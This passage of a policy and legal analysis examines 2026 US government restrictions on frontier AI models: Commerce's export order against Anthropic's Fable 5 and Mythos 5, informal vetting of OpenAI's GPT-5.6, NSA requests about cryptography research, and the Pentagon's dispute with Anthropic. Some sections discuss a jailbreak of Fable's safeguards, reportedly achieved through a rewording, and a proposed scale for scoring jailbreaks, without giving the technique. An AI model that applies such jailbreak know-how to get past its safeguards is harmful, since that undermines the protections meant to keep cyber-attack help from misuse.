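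The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. If so, Amazon's finding gave officials a reason to act on a plan some already favoured. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Because the Post's account makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, his ownership is a reason for some caution about its emphasis, but it does not refute the reporting. A source close to Anthropic separately confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to remove a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic quickly did so.

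Anthropic revoked the Korean company's access days before the order, so the government did not need export controls to end that access. The episode could still have persuaded officials that they couldn't rely on Anthropic to choose its own partners. Lutnick's decision in June to restore Mythos 5 only to named organisations fits that concern.

Another official gave a third explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites Axios' report that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government's own security systems were stronger, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, even fixing the jailbreak perfectly would not have been enough, which contradicts Sacks. Officials may have had different reasons for supporting the same order.

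### What testing informed the order

The test Amazon reported is the only one publicly known to have prompted the decision. Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. That was probably enough time for a skilled team to reproduce the jailbreak, but not to compare Fable thoroughly with rival models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denied that the department had acted on a tip, telling a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global, when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that another part of the department did that work and referred to CAISI. His answer does not make clear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before 12 June or had only tested Fable in general.

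According to Anthropic, the government tested the safeguards before launch, but Amazon had not yet found its technique. After the order, CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards, its assessment seems at odds with the decision to shut the model down. But this account comes from Anthropic, and safeguards can be very strong by industry standards and still fall short of what officials think a Mythos-class model needs.

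Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who prepared them. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had evaluated every developer's models against the same standard. In testimony a month later, Kessler touched on only a few of their questions.

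The disagreement was harder to resolve because there was no common scale for scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to exploit it, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's results, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, since it relied largely on a simple change of wording. Officials would still have to decide what total score justifies a shutdown.

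### Amazon's role

Amazon had little obvious financial reason to harm Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and had early access to Mythos as a Glasswing partner. But Amazon also develops its own models, and it would suffer if criminals used Fable against its cloud customers.

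Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also warned Bessent about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. If this is accurate, officials turned a general warning into an order against one company. The sources had an interest in presenting Jassy's role favourably, because the shutdown had embarrassed Amazon. One engineer there said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

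Amazon did not publicly confirm the conversations. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Kessler declined to confirm or deny Jassy's involvement. It is therefore unclear what action, if any, Jassy asked for.

### The law Commerce relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exporting goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the detailed rules under it, the Export Administration Regulations. Many products need no licence for most destinations, and Fable and Mythos did not need one until Lutnick's letter.

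In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a single company in writing that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments first. According to Kessler, BIS also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere.

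#### The two provisions

Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which concerns military intelligence. Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for a "military-intelligence end use" or divert it to a "military-intelligence end user". The section covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it odd that Commerce had used the section against all foreign nationals, and noted that Lutnick had not identified any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

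Commerce's best answer is that a country list does little when the seller cannot identify its customers. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a false identity, or get the model's answers through someone in a friendly country. If Anthropic could not rule this out, Commerce could argue that only a worldwide restriction would remove the risk.

But that argument doesn't apply to everyone the order affected. Anthropic knows the nationality of its own employees, and it could have checked a few large customers individually. According to Axios, Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. To defend a complete ban, Commerce would have to argue that less severe measures had failed or would take too long.

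The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It lists informing a person that a licence is required as an example of such a control, which helps Commerce considerably. However, the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process. Kessler testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. That may be enough for an is-informed letter under the military-intelligence rule, but it does not show that Commerce met the separate conditions of section 4817.

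#### Deemed exports

Under section 734.13 of the regulations, a company that releases controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, if a company in San Jose gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in the next office, that counts as an export to Canada.

Lutnick's letter relied on this rule to cover foreign nationals in the United States. For people abroad, it relied on the ordinary meaning of an export, "sending or taking" the model out of the country. Both are difficult to apply to Fable because most of its users never receive the model.

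### Whether remote use releases a model

Lawyers have considered three things that Anthropic might be exporting when a foreigner uses Fable: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model. The law is clearest on the weights, because they are the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called them the "cleanest fit" for export controls. Alan Rozenshtein was then at the University of Minnesota Law School and was later listed as an Anthropic employee.

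A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

The models' answers do reach the user. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some software for cyber-attacks is controlled. Detailed instructions for building such software might therefore count as technology, and sending them to a foreigner might be an export. This theory covers the output that officials feared, but it doesn't easily justify a ban on every answer, including a recipe or a translated letter. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That defense would depend on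 the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review also criticized Lutnick's letter for naming the two models rather than particular outputs, and for not specifying which controlled items the outputs might help to develop. It added that an output that no one has requested does not yet exist, and that BIS has said merely potential access to technology is not a release.

The broadest theory, based on access to the running model, also best matches the order, but BIS's earlier guidance weighs against it. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a release must reveal the technology itself, which briefly seeing an item does not necessarily do. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

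Commerce could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability without seeing inside it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so it could not easily dismiss the danger.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the translated version of a program's source code that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. The comparison is persuasive but not perfect, because distillation at scale may be easier than reverse engineering and yields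 a working product. Even so, the risk comes from people who send enormous numbers of questions, which is a better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The inference is reasonable, but a court might give it little weight because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

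#### Other objections and other powers

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt because the regulations exclude widely published software, but it had made Fable widely available for use without publishing the code or the weights. The exemption reflects constitutional protection for free speech, which challengers could raise directly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

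The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have provided a firmer basis for controlling model weights by putting some of them on the formal list of controlled technologies, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

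Commerce would still have had advantages in court. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's actions from the statute normally used to challenge agencies. An opponent would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably. Rozenshtein judged the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and considerably stronger than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. But the objections to treating remote use as an export seem stronger than the arguments for it, because Commerce's own earlier guidance supports the objections.

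### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had managed to restore access for Americans.

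Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web. It described its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company could not recover the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic controls.

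Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a judge had decided whether remote use counts as an export, so an injunction would have had no restriction to suspend. It is unclear whether Legion withdrew the case or a judge dismissed it as moot. Either way, Commerce kept its broad reading of the law and could apply it to another model. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the process in the president's June order. His statement makes the voluntary review look less voluntary, because he administers export controls and presented them as the alternative.

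### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

The order applied only to Anthropic, which already had a poor relationship with the administration. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation, and the Pentagon had since designated it a supply chain risk. After the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" vindicated the decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. His comment makes it understandable to suspect that the earlier dispute caused the order, but doesn't show that it did.

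In the post that Semafor quoted, Sacks wrote that those who tied the order to the Pentagon dispute were "wrong" and that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities. He was defending the administration, so his denial carries limited weight by itself, but other evidence partly supports it. The first warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, the administration had recently approved 111 new users of Mythos, and it lifted the controls in less than three weeks. If the administration had simply wanted to ruin Anthropic, it could have kept the controls in place longer, especially as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

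An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level set by Mythos and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The models did differ in ability. Mythos Preview had scored well above GPT-5.5 on CAISI's ExploitBench test, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But the administration's stated complaint concerned what users could get out of Fable, and on the evidence in Amazon's report, they could get the same from GPT-5.5. Treating Anthropic differently would therefore be justified under a rule based on what a model can do without safeguards, but not under one based on what the jailbreak had produced.

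*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials soon also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This weakens the claim that only Anthropic faced restrictions, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a legal order. The difference may reflect political hostility, but it may also reflect timing, since Anthropic had already released Fable and, by the administration's account, had refused to withdraw it voluntarily.

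The evidence that Anthropic was formally treated differently from other developers is therefore stronger than the evidence of political revenge. Officials had at least two security concerns specific to Anthropic, the jailbreak and the additions to its list of partners, but they acted without a published standard and gave inconsistent public explanations. The best evidence would be the answer to the House members' question about other developers. If Commerce tested rival models in the same way and found them less dangerous, the results would support its decision. If it did not test them, it had little basis for treating Fable as a special case.

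## Restriction by request, delay and unpublished review

The export order bound Anthropic because Commerce claimed a legal power to issue it. Officials can often get a similar result without using such a power. They can object to a company's plans, ask it to postpone a launch, comment on its list of early customers, or keep testing a model while the company waits. None of these steps has to produce a document that a court could review.

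How much these methods restrict a model depends on how the company responds. An objection to a customer works as a veto if the company never overrides one, and a review with no end date works as a ban if the company won't launch until the review is over.

### The April objection to more Mythos users

The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House objected in late April to adding about 70 more Mythos users. In the version of the report that Hindustan Times republished, a White House official neither confirmed nor denied the objection, and said only that the administration was balancing innovation and security while working with the private sector.

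Officials had a specific reason to worry about security, because Anthropic had said the week before that it was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos. Each organisation given access also adds staff and accounts that an intruder could exploit. But organisations left off the list had to look for flaws in their own systems without the model.

The worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the new users and the government was a weaker reason to keep those users out. AI companies can give chosen customers priority, so Anthropic could have promised the government a share of its capacity. It had also just signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, though that would take time to arrive.

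The objection only delayed the expansion. By June the administration had approved a longer list of 111 organisations, according to the Washington Post's account of the events before the export order. It is unclear whether officials changed their minds because of better vetting, more computing power or warmer relations with the company.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios called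 this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. That is true only if Anthropic held back Mythos in April without a government request.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI's descriptions of the process differed. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Decoder reported that Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described OpenAI sharing names and the government giving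 feedback. The three versions are compatible if OpenAI treated negative feedback as final.

A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. The strongest version, Sol, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical". The company also conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

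OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model publicly two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His remarks, as reported, do not show whether the changes made the model safer or mainly satisfied officials.

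A White House official disputed the term "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally accurate, and the official did not deny that the government had made the request. But OpenAI acted as though it needed permission. The statement also fits poorly with the messages to developers about which partners the government had "cleared". The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, though it could also concern Mythos 5, which Lutnick allowed back into limited use on the same day.

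The practice continued after GPT-5.6. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), and a White House official again denied giving approvals. By September, The Information was describing trusted-partner status as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" (*Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

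### The NSA's reported reviews

On 6 December VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA tests unreleased models and occasionally slows them. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

If the claim refers to models unknown to the public, it is the most serious evidence so far that the voluntary process works like a licence. But VandeHei named no models, companies or dates, and quoted nobody from the NSA or the developers about it. "Pulled back" could describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Commerce forced off the market in June, or the narrower launch of GPT-5.6. "Rejected" is harder to match with a known case. It also contradicts the White House's statement in July that no permission is required, unless the official meant only that the companies had no legal duty to obey.

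Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to a group of US organisations, may be another example. But outsiders can't distinguish a model the NSA has held up from one its developer has postponed because of a technical problem or a chip shortage. To confirm VandeHei's claim, someone would need to identify a model and show that the company had planned to release it sooner.

### The request to pause encryption research

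Better evidence supports VandeHei's report that the administration asked developers to pause work bearing on encryption, which protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets. The request came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google warned the government about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

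The New York Times had reported the request three days earlier. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP.

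OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and that OpenAI moved its remaining research to a "need to know" basis. These restrictions resemble what the NSA reportedly wanted, but Chen had good reason to impose them regardless.

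Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography on the day news of Chen's message appeared. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of several new encryption standards and were among the topics Chen had told OpenAI's staff to avoid. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. The two companies may have received different requests or interpreted the same one differently.

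On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger encryption faster. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid". The agencies that gave the warning also said there was no immediate danger.

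OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, reported them promptly, and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted internal access to the findings and withheld their methods, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, took this to mean the companies were still running tests.

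The White House publicly promoted the joint statement, so the companies' resistance evidently did not cause an open break. They seem to have accepted secrecy and tighter controls while refusing to stop altogether. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

### Why companies agree

Fear of formal action probably mattered a good deal in June. Less than two weeks before the request to OpenAI, Commerce had shown it could take a rival's main product off the market in an evening. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, and a sudden shutdown would have alarmed investors.

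OpenAI's stated reason was that a short limited release was "the strongest path to broader availability". A company might reason this way without being threatened. By accepting two weeks of restrictions, it could avoid a dispute of unknown length and stay in the talks on the framework for later launches. OpenAI and Anthropic also have government business to consider. OpenAI sells to the military, and in April Anthropic was trying to repair relations with an administration that had tried to cut ties with it.

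Companies also comply because they agree with officials. OpenAI had planned for a staggered launch, and Chen's warning about encryption suggests Chen thought the danger was real. Because these motives overlap, a company's compliance does not by itself show that officials coerced it.

### Persuasion and coercion in US law

American courts have dealt with informal pressure mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard officials'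 "thinly veiled threats".

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurance market Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing its regulatory violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over a business to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered four factors, none decisive by itself, which the table applies to GPT-5.6.

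| Factor | Evidence of persuasion | Evidence of coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI called it a request, and Altman called the talks collaborative | An unnamed source said Washington had cautioned OpenAI not to launch without approval |
| Power over the company | The June order created no licensing power | Commerce had just used export controls against Anthropic |
| Whether the company perceived a threat | OpenAI described its situation as voluntary | It accepted limits it had publicly criticised |
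| Mention of harmful consequences | No published account contains an explicit threat | Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic order, raised the launch with Altman |

On this evidence, a court could rule either way on coercion. A challenger would also have to show that officials had suppressed speech. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quotes John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech group, calling AI an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". Courts have treated computer code as speech, but they have also upheld limits aimed at what code does rather than what it expresses. Officials worried about hacking can argue that they were restricting a tool, whereas Rhode Island's commission and, according to the association, Vullo objected to a message.

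Because of that difference, the two precedents apply only loosely to most security requests about models. Officials with a valid power to restrict a dangerous product may generally tell the company that they are considering using that power, and many regulators settle cases this way. The precedents would matter much more if evidence emerged that officials had delayed a model because of its political answers or its developer's criticism of the president.

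The encryption request comes closer to protected speech, because a mathematical paper is expression. If the NSA had threatened Anthropic's contracts to stop it from publishing one, Anthropic would have had a strong claim. Courts demand exceptional justification for blocking publication in advance, even on national security grounds. But no report mentions such a threat, and the NSA is allowed to ask. It has asked before, and in 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

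Even a good claim might have no suitable plaintiff. OpenAI was working with the administration and had little reason to sue over a 13-day delay. A customer left off the list could sue, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their harm. An excluded bank would face the same difficulty if OpenAI said it had chosen the partners itself. Claims that don't involve speech face another obstacle because the statute normally used to challenge agencies covers only final agency action, and a phone call asking for two more weeks may not qualify.

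### Speed and equal treatment

Quiet cooperation worked faster and did less damage in June than the formal order had. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, and about 20 companies could use it in the meantime. Fable 5 was off the market for longer, and nobody outside Anthropic could use it. Officials can also revise a request easily, and they can make one without having to defend a broad reading of export law.

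Secrecy in the encryption case is meant to give defenders time to replace a weak method before attackers learn where to look. Banks, for example, have to test a fix with their payment processors before attackers can use the flaw. VandeHei, who disclosed the arrangement, called it "smart, proactive thinking".

When reviews are unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike. In the week OpenAI finally released GPT-5.6, Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models. Officials may have reviewed those models and found them less capable, or they may not have asked to see them. If the NSA asked only two of the three companies to pause encryption research, the third could gain a lead.

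Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in a Fortune article by Roytburg and Nolan that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Critics quoted in the article warned that without published criteria or appeals, the government could discriminate between companies and leave those it disfavored with no legal recourse. They did not show that the government had done so, though the secrecy they criticized would make such discrimination hard to demonstrate.

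Sean Cairncross's office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Earlier in June, Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times. That removed the most obvious way for outsiders to compare the evidence against different American models. CAISI was publishing again by July, at least on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The need to hide a flaw does not justify hiding every request. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that they had found weaknesses in encryption without revealing how. The government could likewise disclose that it had asked a company to delay a model, and for how long, without helping anyone misuse the model.

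## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power of a buyer

As a very large customer, the Pentagon can stop buying from a developer, or declare it a security risk and make other contractors drop its product too. In early 2026 it did both to Anthropic, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. One federal court has since found that the declaration was illegal retaliation, while another found that it was a reasonable security decision.

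### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

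In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that had promised to obey the law could still use a model to combine millions of lawfully held records that reveal little about anyone separately.

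The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict what the law allows, and it also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael called it an "approval role in the operational decision chain". It is a real problem for a commander to have to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation, even if the supplier usually agrees.

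### From deadline to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

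The formal analysis came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two laws the next day. Anthropic received his letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

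Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the only analysis of whether the company was dangerous. His memo partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is more a negotiator's complaint than a security finding. For one of the two designations, Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. This partly separates the job of judging the threat from that of seeking a concession.

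### What a designation requires

A customer can stop buying without a security finding, but a designation requires one and also affects other companies. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains the newer of the two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose key section is 41 U.S.C. 4713. The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampering. The table compares the measures, including the two social media posts.

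| Measure | Legal test | What it bars | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | No security finding | Nothing outside the buyer's own purchases | Lawful, as Lin stressed |
| Designation under section 3252 | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Supplying such systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Struck down in August |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology | Contracts with the agency and subcontracts for its work | Upheld in September |
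| Hegseth's post | None; the government conceded that no statute supported the boycott | All business between Anthropic and military contractors | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Trump's post | None stated | Use by any federal agency | Ruled unlawful in August |

Both laws require the secretary to determine in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Under section 3252 the secretary must also tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but an agency can postpone both if it finds an urgent national security interest.

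The section 3252 designation formally restricted contractors less than Hegseth's post suggested. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department assured the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon might forbid that in some other way.

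Customers had reacted long before they could read those assurances. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The California ruling

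Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

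A plaintiff claiming retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

The Pentagon argued that it had acted because of Anthropic's contract position and would have seen the same risk if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not accept this, for several reasons. The two limits had been in force for two years. In that time the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The president and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and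 "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited the company's dealings with the press. The government also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have spared the company.

The last of these reasons is the weakest, because a department can lose trust in a supplier during a negotiation, and a late signature may not restore it. The memo and the posts are much harder to explain away, because they cite the company's public statements as grounds for the decision.

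Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic could have pointed this out if it had received the memo before the designation. Lin therefore held that the lack of advance notice violated due process, since the government had shown no emergency to justify it.

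Lin interpreted section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, which a company does not commit by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon also did not discuss milder measures in its notices to Congress. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, and she rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation.

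### The D.C. Circuit ruling

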